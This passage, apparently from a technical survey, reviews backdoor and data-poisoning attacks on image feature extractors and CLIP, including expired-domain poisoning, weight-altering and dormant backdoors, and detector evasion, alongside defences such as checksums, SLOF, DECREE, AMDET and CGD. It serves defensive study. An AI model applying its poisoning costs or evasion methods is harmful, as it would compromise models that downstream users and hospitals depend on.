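Adding clean data weakens the attack less than one might expect. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect on the features was about the same in a dataset of 50,000 pairs as in one of 3 million. With 75, the effect persisted in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis infer that once a dataset contains enough poisoned pairs, it can grow without weakening the attack. The results would also fit an attack that weakens when the poisoned share falls below roughly 0.01%, and the experiment didn't include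 datasets large enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Expired domains

The attacker still has to get poisoned images into somebody's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do it. Many web-scale datasets are lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

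In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Buying enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images.

Forty thousand images is more than 130 times the 300 pairs that backdoored the smaller models, but the same share of their larger dataset. However, someone who buys a domain controls only the images, because the captions are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack with this limit on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) whose captions already suited their purpose, then trained an OpenCLIP model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen photograph as intended 60% of the time.

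That test did not involve a trigger. In the experiments on CC3M, planting a trigger took about a hundred times as many poisoned pairs as targeting a single photograph, so the 60% does not apply to backdoors. Neither study tested whether 40,000 images with unaltered captions would plant a working trigger in a model trained on 400 million pairs.

Buying a domain affects only later downloads, so it cannot change a model that is already trained. But new downloads are common. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, served no images, and counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly a year it took to collect.

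They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none in CC3M or LAION-400M. Their search of LAION-400M was far from complete, because about 183 million of its images had changed since release and they could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

Open training data therefore has a drawback, because the same list that lets a defender search for triggers also lets an attacker find out which domains to buy before the next model is trained. With closed datasets, such as those behind CLIP and DINOv2, an attacker would have to guess which pages the makers collect.

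A related attack targets datasets built from scheduled copies of a website. For example, an attacker can edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied, and the copy keeps the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing. The attack mainly threatens language models.

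### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and suggested that they publish a checksum for every image. Six datasets now include checksums: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION collections. The researchers also added optional checksum verification to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no checksums.

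Checking discards many harmless images, because images on the web change for ordinary reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who enforces the check therefore loses two-thirds of the dataset. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design images to pass it. Even exact matching misses any poison that was already present when the maintainer recorded the image.

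### Backdoors put directly into the weights

Whoever distributes an extractor can poison it by altering its weights, without changing the training data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced this attack for self-supervised extractors. The attacker is either a dishonest maker or someone who downloads a clean extractor, alters it and republishes it. They need unlabelled images and at least one photograph of the target class, which they can find online. They need no access to the user's data or training.

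The altered extractor gives every triggered image nearly the same features as the attacker's photograph, and barely changes the features of ordinary images. When the user then trains a head on clean data, the head learns to recognise the target class and gives triggered images the same label.

The table shows results for heads on extractors that Jia and colleagues trained themselves. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, which covers about a tenth of the picture and is much larger than the trigger in the running example.

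| Extractor trained on | User's task | Attack success, clean extractor | Attack success, altered extractor | Clean accuracy, clean extractor | Clean accuracy, altered extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
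| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

The clean extractors show high attack success rates on SVHN because the target class, the digit one, is the most common. A user who compared clean accuracies would find no reason for suspicion in any row, and on SVHN would prefer the poisoned extractor. Jia and colleagues also report high success rates for attacks on an ImageNet extractor from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP.

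The attacker has to foresee the user's task to some extent, because the attack works only if the user's head classifies the attacker's photograph correctly. On STL-10, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with one photograph of a truck, but 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with two others. An attacker can reduce the risk of failure by using several photographs. With all three together, the success rate was 99.2%.

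Many users can build heads on the same extractor, and each head built for the task the attacker expected inherits the backdoor. If a user built a head for a different task, the extractor would still give triggered images nearly identical features, so the head would probably give them all the same label, though not one the attacker had chosen.

A person can easily see a large white square, but fainter triggers are less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that existing faint triggers mostly fail in altered extractors. WaNet's slight warping, for example, succeeded 10.9% of the time on average. They attribute this to self-supervised training, which teaches an extractor to give an image and its recoloured copy similar features. An extractor that completely ignored changes like recolouring could not respond to them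 as triggers.

The INACTIVE attack alters images in ways that the extractor has not learned to ignore but that people hardly notice. The attacker has the same powers as in *BadEncoder* and also knows how the maker altered images during training. Over six combinations of extractor and task, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average. Mean clean accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for clean extractors. On Google's ImageNet extractor, the attack's success rate averaged 98.7% over three tasks, again without lowering clean accuracy.

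### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Many researchers have treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence because it tends to overwrite a backdoor, but the protection is uneven. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP with a BadNets backdoor reduced the attack success rate from 91% to 4% on one dataset, but only from 98% to 64% on another.

In one attack, a malicious provider prepares the model so that the trigger has no effect until the user fine-tunes the model for a new task. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker prepares the attack on ImageNet, without access to the user's data.

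In the main test, the users adapted CLIP to five collections of photographs, of subjects such as pets, flowers and food, with 16 training images per class. They used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices. The trigger succeeded on at most 0.6% of images before fine-tuning and on 99.2% to 99.7% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of an unaltered model's.

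Li and colleagues' claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task seems too strong. The target in each of their tests was the first class of the user's dataset, and their explanation assumes that a concept such as "dog" has similar features in different datasets. An attacker would presumably still have to guess a class that the user's task includes.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) states that requirement explicitly. The attacker must anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and needs some images of the same kind as the user's, but not the user's own. The user then trains every layer on clean data. The table gives success rates over all triggered test images, including those that already belong to the target class.

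| Extractor | User's task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers, 10 classes | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial and satellite scenes, 45 classes | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| CLIP | Aerial and satellite scenes, 45 classes | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Lymph-node tissue, 2 classes | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| CLIP | Lymph-node tissue, 2 classes | 12.9% | 73.3% |

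The tissue results look stronger than they are because the target class is "no tumour", and a perfect classifier without a backdoor would already score about 50%. CLIP's 73.3% means the trigger hides a little under half of the tumours, which would still be disastrous in a hospital.

Jin and colleagues also tested the attack on users whose images came from a different collection than the attacker's. For these tests they used a stricter rate, which counts an image only if it belongs to another class and the trigger changes its label to the target. On a second set of aerial images, the rate was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2. But the rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04% when the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the digits and their labels were the same.

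This failure is hard to reconcile with a dormant backdoor that works on any task. The users in *Dormant Backdoor* had only 16 examples per class, all ordinary photographs that resemble the attacker's ImageNet images. The users in *Poison-then-Hide* had thousands of specialised images and retrained the whole network, so their models probably moved farther from the released weights. Jin and colleagues did not include the dormant backdoor in their comparison, so we don't know how well it would work on satellite or tissue images.

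### Whether a frozen extractor avoids these attacks

Freezing the extractor doesn't protect a user from *BadEncoder* or INACTIVE, since researchers tested both attacks by training new heads on a frozen extractor. Freezing can even help an attacker. According to Jin and colleagues, an older attack called Latent Backdoor succeeds 99% of the time if the user freezes the early layers and 0% if the user fine-tunes all of them.

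It is less clear whether the two newer attacks would work through a new head on a frozen extractor, because neither paper tested this. The low success rates before fine-tuning are not good evidence of safety. In *Poison-then-Hide*, the released models performed roughly at chance level or below on the user's task, with ResNet-50 reaching 2.1% accuracy on the 45 aerial classes. A model that cannot yet recognise a parking lot is unlikely to classify triggered images as parking lots. With a new head on the frozen extractor, the model would be able to recognise them, and the trigger might then start to work.

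One result from *Dormant Backdoor* suggests that a dormant backdoor might become active even when the user trains only a head on a frozen extractor. The attack still succeeded 94.1% of the time when users chose prompt tuning, which trains only some added inputs and leaves all existing weights unchanged. This shows that a dormant backdoor can become active without any change to the original weights. However, prompt tuning isn't the same as training only a head, because added inputs can change what the network computes.

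### Extractors used only to clean data

If a defender uses the extractor only to audit a dataset and then trains a new classifier from scratch, the extractor's weights never reach that classifier. A backdoor in the extractor can then do harm only by changing which images the audit deletes, which it can do only if some of the suspect images contain its trigger. The clean accuracies under *BadEncoder* and INACTIVE support this, because they indicate that the backdoors hardly change the features of ordinary images.

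Suppose an attacker poisons both the extractor and the dataset with the white square, and the extractor responds to it as strongly as Carlini and Terzis's models responded to their patch, where triggered images had a similarity of 0.78. Most of a stamped truck's nearest neighbours would probably be other stamped images. All 500 stamped images are labelled "deer", so the truck's neighbour disagreement would be close to zero and the audit would keep it. This can happen even if the stamped images are far from real deer in feature space.

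The prototype margin would still flag the stamped images if they lay closer to the average truck or frog than to the average deer. But *BadEncoder* lets the attacker choose where triggered images land in feature space, and an attacker who chose deer would defeat both scores. None of these papers ran a label audit on a backdoored extractor, so this conclusion is based only on the measured features.

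Altered weights are the most serious route for this defender, because one dishonest supplier can provide both the extractor and the dataset.

Web poisoning usually requires more patience, since the attacker must plant the trigger before the maker trains the extractor and then use it again in the suspect dataset. But if the suspect dataset also came from the web, the same poisoned pages could end up in both collections, even if the attacker had never heard of the defender. This is another reason to prefer an extractor whose training data predates the suspect images. Attacks on a single photograph matter little here, because they would mislead the audit about very few images.

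Dormant backdoors are the smallest concern during the audit, because the defender does not fine-tune the extractor at that stage. They become a serious concern if the defender keeps the extractor and fine-tunes it afterwards. An earlier section suggested using one copy for the audit and fine-tuning a second on the images that pass. If the downloaded file contains a dormant backdoor, that fine-tuning could activate it even if the audit removed every poisoned image.

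## Checking an extractor for a backdoor

Someone who has downloaded an extractor can check the file, then the training data if the maker has released it, and finally the weights. Passing a check rules out only the kind of tampering that the check looks for.

### The file

The defender first compares the file's checksum with the one the maker published. A digital signature is safer, because an attacker who replaces a file on a sharing site may also be able to replace the checksum beside it. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

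A match rules out a backdoor that a third party added after the release, but not one that a dishonest maker or poisoned training data introduced earlier.

A more ambitious check would require the maker to supply a mathematical proof that it had run an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating those alone. Even a complete proof would not show that the agreed data was free of poison.

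### The training data

If the training data is public, a defender can search it for poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of DBD, present a way to do this for image-text pairs. They first train a CLIP-type model on the suspect pairs, then look at where each image lies in the model's feature space.

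Images with the same trigger form a tight cluster far from everything else. In the whole dataset, each triggered image would have many others close to it, so the test compares each image with a small random batch instead. If one image in 10,000 has the trigger, a triggered image in a batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only one there. In that case, its nearest neighbours are distant, ordinary images.

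The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ_o k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

Suppose a poisoned image is 0.9 away from its 16th nearest neighbour, while each of its neighbours is 0.6 away from its own 16th nearest neighbour. The poisoned image's SLOF is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An ordinary image in a region of even density scores about 1.

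The table gives results for SLOF on CC3M, the collection of captioned web images that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. The last two columns show the share of clean images that a defender would have to flag to catch 95% of the poison.

| Attack | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, vision transformer | Clean images flagged, ResNet-50 | Clean images flagged, vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.25% | 22.9% |
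| Blended | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.03% | 62.7% |
| SIG | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.04% | 13.0% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.987 | 0.862 | 4.4% | 56.1% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.971 | 0.715 | 11.2% | 79.1% |

The test works much better with a ResNet-50 than with a transformer. The choice of score also matters, since k-dist flagged only 0.07% of clean images for the Blended attack on the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other network on what remains.

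The last row is the hardest case, where the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target. These images have less in common because their captions differ. On CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind, SLOF's AUROC for this attack was 0.897 even with a ResNet-50.

Even a low false-alarm rate flags many clean images when the dataset is large. The researchers could download 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned images. In the best case (the patch attack on a ResNet-50), catching 95% of them would also flag about 5,750 clean images, so fewer than 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned. That is acceptable if the defender simply deletes every flagged image, but finding out whether anyone attacked the dataset would mean looking through thousands of clean ones.

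Deletion worked well against most triggers. After the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the most suspicious images and retrained, the success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch attack and from 95% to 0% for the attack with unchanged captions. The attack that used a colour filter as its trigger still succeeded on 9.6% of images, and the attack with several triggers and targets succeeded on 15%. Accuracy barely changed, partly because many of the deleted pairs were useless anyway, such as those with placeholders for images that were no longer available.

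Scoring the whole of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four graphics cards, not counting the roughly 100 GPU hours spent training the model that supplies the features. Someone checking a released model could probably skip that training, because the released model was already trained on the data to be scored. This would work for OpenCLIP but not for OpenAI's CLIP or DINOv2, whose training data is not public. Huang and colleagues did not test extractors trained on images alone.

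The tests included an attacker who knows about the method, controls training and adds a penalty for high SLOF scores on triggered images. This made the poison slightly easier to detect. A more realistic attacker, who can only supply data, would do better to keep the captions accurate. Passing the check is therefore good evidence against a single trigger with false captions, but weaker evidence against poison with accurate captions.

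### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their search on CC3M without adding poison. The highest-scoring images included many similar pictures that shared one caption, about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. The picture and caption appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the pairs. That is three times the share that had been enough for a deliberate patch attack.

To find out whether models had learned this as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make any image match the caption. The resulting pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images with their own CC3M model, and on 98.9% with a ResNet-50 that the OpenCLIP project had trained on CC12M and released. As a control, they ran the search twice with a caption about great white sharks, and the patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images.

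The control is not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise. Part of the effect may also have an innocent explanation, since adding a patch that shows a birthday cake should make an image match a birthday cake caption somewhat better in any good model. But a success rate above 90% on photographs of other things means that the patch nearly always outweighs the rest of the picture, as a backdoor trigger would.

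The OpenCLIP file was a genuine release, so its checksum would match, and there is no sign that anyone attacked the dataset. An honest maker can therefore release a model that fails a backdoor test, so a failed test does not prove an attack. Anyone who discovers such a trigger can still exploit it as if they had planted it.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

If the training data is unavailable, the defender can examine only the weights. Older scanners were designed for classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes images into each class, and flags a class if its pattern is unusually small. An extractor has no classes to test this way. The defender could add a classification head and scan the result, but this finds the backdoor only if the head's task includes the attacker's target.

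*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem on an extractor whose backdoor targeted the digit one. Neural Cleanse, which raises an alarm at scores above 2, gave 2.18 for a head trained on house numbers, but only 1.23 for one trained on everyday objects and 1.49 for one trained on traffic signs.

Their own method, DECREE, needs neither labels nor a head. It relies on the fact that a backdoored extractor gives all triggered images nearly the same features. Among 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored extractor, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE looks for a small pattern with this effect:

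1. Take some ordinary images, which need not come from the extractor's training data.
2. Stamp them all with the same pattern t through a mask m, so that x becomes (1 − m)x + mt. For each pixel, the mask ranges from 0 (keep the image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern).
3. Adjust m and t by gradient descent so that the stamped images have an average similarity above 0.99 and the mask is as small as possible.
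4. Report a backdoor if the pattern amounts to less than 10% of a full image.

A small pattern that makes all images look alike to an extractor is the sign of a backdoor. The pattern's size matters because a large enough pattern covers the picture, and so has the same effect on a clean extractor.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 extractors. It missed three of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP models whose backdoor was tied to text descriptions of the target. The scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small extractors. It also worked on extractors trained on CIFAR-10 when the defender had only images from STL-10.

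These error rates apply to a narrow range of cases. Every extractor was a ResNet, whereas DINOv2 and most of the other candidates for a label audit are vision transformers. The researchers also included only strong backdoors. Attacks that used an image as the target, for example, had to succeed at least 99% of the time.

An attacker can also evade the scan. When Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor that kept triggered images from becoming too similar, the smallest pattern that DECREE could find rose to 14% of the image, above the threshold. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, but the extractor was still dangerous.

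DECREE can also miss triggers spread across the whole image, such as one from the group behind CTRL, and some stealthier attacks. It would probably also have difficulty detecting INACTIVE, the attack from the previous section that hides its trigger in faint changes to the whole image. It may not detect a dormant backdoor either, because such a backdoor has no effect until fine-tuning. A pass therefore shows only that the search found no small, fixed patch that gives all images the same features.

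### Scanning CLIP's text half

CLIP has one extractor for images and another for text. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a newer detector that scans the text extractor for triggers made of words or characters. AMDET does not examine the image extractor, so it does not help a defender who audits labels with image features alone. It is more relevant to someone who classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions, although that person writes the descriptions and is unlikely to include the attacker's trigger by accident.

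A text extractor splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each. In a backdoored model, a trigger draws most of the network's attention to itself, and the vectors for all the tokens become alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8. AMDET searches for an input with this effect. Words cannot be adjusted gradually, so it inserts an adjustable vector at the beginning of each test sentence and uses gradient descent to change it until the tokens' vectors become similar and the sentence's overall output moves away from its original meaning.

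The search also compares the output with that of a reference extractor that Wang and colleagues assume is clean, normally the official CLIP or an earlier model from the same family. When they removed this comparison, AMDET found none of the backdoored models.

AMDET's search also finds natural backdoors, which nobody planted. In OpenAI's official CLIP, it found a vector that made the model ignore the rest of the sentence. An image generator given this vector produced nearly the same picture whatever the accompanying text described. To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the vector. The loss around a planted backdoor tends to form a smooth, symmetrical bowl, while the loss around a natural one is irregular.

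Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones fine-tuned on ordinary captions. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report. Each range covers two types of attack. LongCLIP is a version of CLIP for longer texts.

| Model | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 91% to 92% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 95% to 98% | 13% |
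| SigLIP | 79% to 80% | 0% |

One scan took five to six minutes on a single graphics card. In further tests on CLIP, precision was only 76%, which would mean false alarms on about 31% of clean models if the tests again used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Even with a false alarm rate of 13%, only about one alarm in fifteen would be real if one CLIP model in a hundred on a sharing site had a backdoor.

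AMDET's recall was still 96% to 97% when attackers trained their models to keep the tokens' vectors apart, but it fell to about 80% when attackers planted several triggers.

AMDET needs a clean relative of the suspect model, so it is best suited to checking altered copies, such as a version of CLIP that a stranger has fine-tuned. A checksum cannot show whether such a copy has a backdoor, because any fine-tuned copy differs from the original. But AMDET cannot certify the original, because it assumes the original is clean.

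### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

It is unclear whether a detector should report the birthday cake or the natural backdoor in CLIP. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this difficulty is fundamental, because nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

To support this, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result tended to classify other images as cats when they showed a hat. Hats are ordinary objects, the labels are correct, and a photographer could have taken such pictures innocently. Even without tampered training data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work which found that antlers tend to make CIFAR-10 models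 classify other animals as deer.

Every defence depends on an assumption, and an attacker who violates that assumption can evade the defence. The spectral-signature method assumes that poisoned and clean images separate in feature space, and Qi and colleagues built attacks that avoid this separation. Neural Cleanse and DECREE assume a small trigger, and the density test assumes that triggered images lie far from all others.

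Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker cannot violate so cheaply, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the amount by which one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on such examples after training on k of them. Suppose the output is the model's confidence in the label "deer" on images stamped with a white square. The square is a strong trigger if each additional stamped image in training raises that confidence a lot. An attacker could choose a weaker trigger, but then some natural feature in the data would be a stronger one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

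Under this assumption, and if a linear formula predicts well enough how each training example affects the model, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly takes too long, so they use an approximation. They tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case). In every case, the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

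The method takes far too much computation for a large extractor, since the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the dataset for each attack. The assumption can also fail. In one test with 5% of the images poisoned, the model had already learned the trigger so well that more examples made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random subsets solved this.

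The general argument shows that the result of any test depends on what its designers decided to count as suspicious. It is not a theorem, and it concerns training data rather than weights. It also does not show that ordinary triggers are hard to find. For example, a white square in the same corner of 500 photographs is not a natural feature of trucks and ships, and several methods find it reliably.

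### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stricter kind of limit for the case where a customer pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

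Their first construction works with any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks every input for a valid digital signature and takes over the output when it finds one. Only the trainer has the signing key, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee applies to black-box tests, which can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It relies on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who has downloaded the model can also inspect its weights, where the signature checker may be easy to spot.

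The second construction withstands white-box tests, in which the defender sees every weight and all the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this is a strictly stronger guarantee, because a white-box tester can do everything that a black-box tester can. The construction uses a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

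The vectors g_i are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w_i, so the network is a frozen random extractor with a trained head. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure except for drawing the g_i from a distribution with a hidden regularity. The trainer designs this regularity so that adding a secret pattern to any input flips the sign of every feature and therefore changes the predicted class. Telling this distribution from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems that are the basis of much modern cryptography.

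This result applies to a network whose hidden layer is random, whereas DINOv2 and CLIP learned their weights from data. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, so the proof does not cover someone who only plants images on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them.

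The secret also gives the attacker less advantage than it seems to, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that are at least as effective, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The paper offers a different construction for deeper networks, in which the secret is a pattern z that can be added to any input x with almost no change in the output. Nobody can efficiently find such patterns in honestly trained networks of this type, but they exist there too, so even someone with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell an honest network from a backdoored one.

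This proof requires the first layer to be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values to a much smaller number m, and the later layers to neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A test can still beat chance by roughly √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. Compressing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 30 would leave an advantage of about 10%. The usual pretrained extractors do not have this design. If one did, a label audit might still work, because a truck with the pattern z would still have the features of a truck, but tests that look for the trigger itself in the features would fail.

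Two papers apply these ideas to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a weak signal under random noise in the layers that follow the extractor. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors did little better than guessing. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) change only the output layer, by strengthening a direction that already separates two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can detect this efficiently.

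Both attacks leave the feature extractor unchanged, so a defender who keeps the extractor and trains a new head removes the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues also point out a weakness in the proof by Choudhary and colleagues. The proof shows that a defender cannot distinguish the backdoored weights from the original weights with noise added, but nobody normally releases a model with such noise. A defender who has the original file can therefore see that the weights were changed, though not whether the change is harmless. The conjecture assumes that the defender has no clean copy for comparison.

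These results rule out a test that certifies every possible extractor, but existing tests can still be useful against the attacks that people have built. Cryptography may also not help an attacker who works only through labels. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for triggers that follow a secret rule instead of a fixed pattern. The attacker can install such a rule only if a model can learn it from poisoned labels, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

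Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The result is about reconstructing a trigger from examples of it, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. A defender who has just downloaded an extractor usually has no triggered examples.

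## Defending with an extractor that cannot be certified

No available test can certify a downloaded extractor, so a defender has to plan for a possible backdoor. They can keep the extractor's weights out of the deployed model, rebuild the parts they distrust, or compare its behaviour with that of other extractors. Each option limits the harm under different assumptions.

### Using CLIP to sort the data

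*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* presents a method called CGD, in which CLIP helps to clean a dataset but its weights never enter the final classifier. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset, backdoor included. Each training image then gets two scores, which the paper calls entropies:

- CLIP score: −log of the probability that CLIP gives to the image's suspect label
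- model score: −log of the probability that the suspect classifier gives to that label after five epochs

Suppose an image of a truck is stamped with a white square and labelled "deer". If CLIP gives "deer" a probability of 1%, the CLIP score is 4.6, compared with 0.1 for a real deer that CLIP gives 90%. The suspect classifier has already learned to link the white square with "deer" and gives that label a probability of 99%, so the model score is only 0.01. A high CLIP score suggests a false label, and a very low model score suggests a trigger. The model score can therefore expose clean-label poison, which a label audit misses because the labels are correct.

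CGD ranks all images by each score. It treats an image as clean if it is outside both the top 20% of CLIP scores and the bottom 20% of model scores. It treats an image as triggered if it is in the top 10% of CLIP scores or the bottom 10% of model scores, and sets the rest aside. (The paper gives these thresholds in two contradictory ways. This version fits its remark that about 70% of the data ends up in the clean set.)

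The defender then fine-tunes the suspect classifier with three losses at once. The first trains it on the clean set, the second pushes it away from the suspect labels of the triggered set, and the third pulls its outputs on the triggered set towards CLIP's. CLIP therefore both sorts the data and helps train the deployed model. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% with all three losses and 53.5% without the third.

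The table gives attack success rates for five of the eleven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 test. Each attack poisoned 5% of the dataset, except SIG, a clean-label attack, which poisoned half the target class.

| Attack | No defence | DBD | CGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 93.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 96.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| SIG | 93.9% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
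| FLIP | 99.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Across all eleven attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Sorting and fine-tuning took under three minutes once the suspect classifier was trained. The clean-label results are less general than they look, because a trigger on half the target class is very easy to learn. If only a few well-chosen images were poisoned, as in *Wicked Oddities*, their model scores might not be as low.

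### How good CLIP has to be

The earlier result with a very weak CLIP came from adding random noise to CLIP's outputs. CGD kept every attack's success rate at or below 5% even when the noise reduced CLIP's accuracy to 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on TinyImageNet. Those accuracies are still far above chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet.

Even without added noise, CLIP classified only 13.4% of photographed house numbers (SVHN) correctly, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. CGD still stopped the Blended attack on this dataset, but an attack called BPP succeeded on 100% of triggered images after the defence. Because CLIP was nearly useless here, CGD had to rely on the model score, which evidently did not expose BPP's trigger. A defender should therefore compare CLIP's accuracy on the task with chance before using it this way.

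### When CLIP has a backdoor too

The same paper tests CGD with three backdoored versions of CLIP. All three use a BadNets patch as the trigger, as does the suspect dataset.

| Backdoor in CLIP | Clean accuracy | Success of the dataset's trigger | Success of CLIP's trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, different target class | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
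| Same trigger, same target class | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

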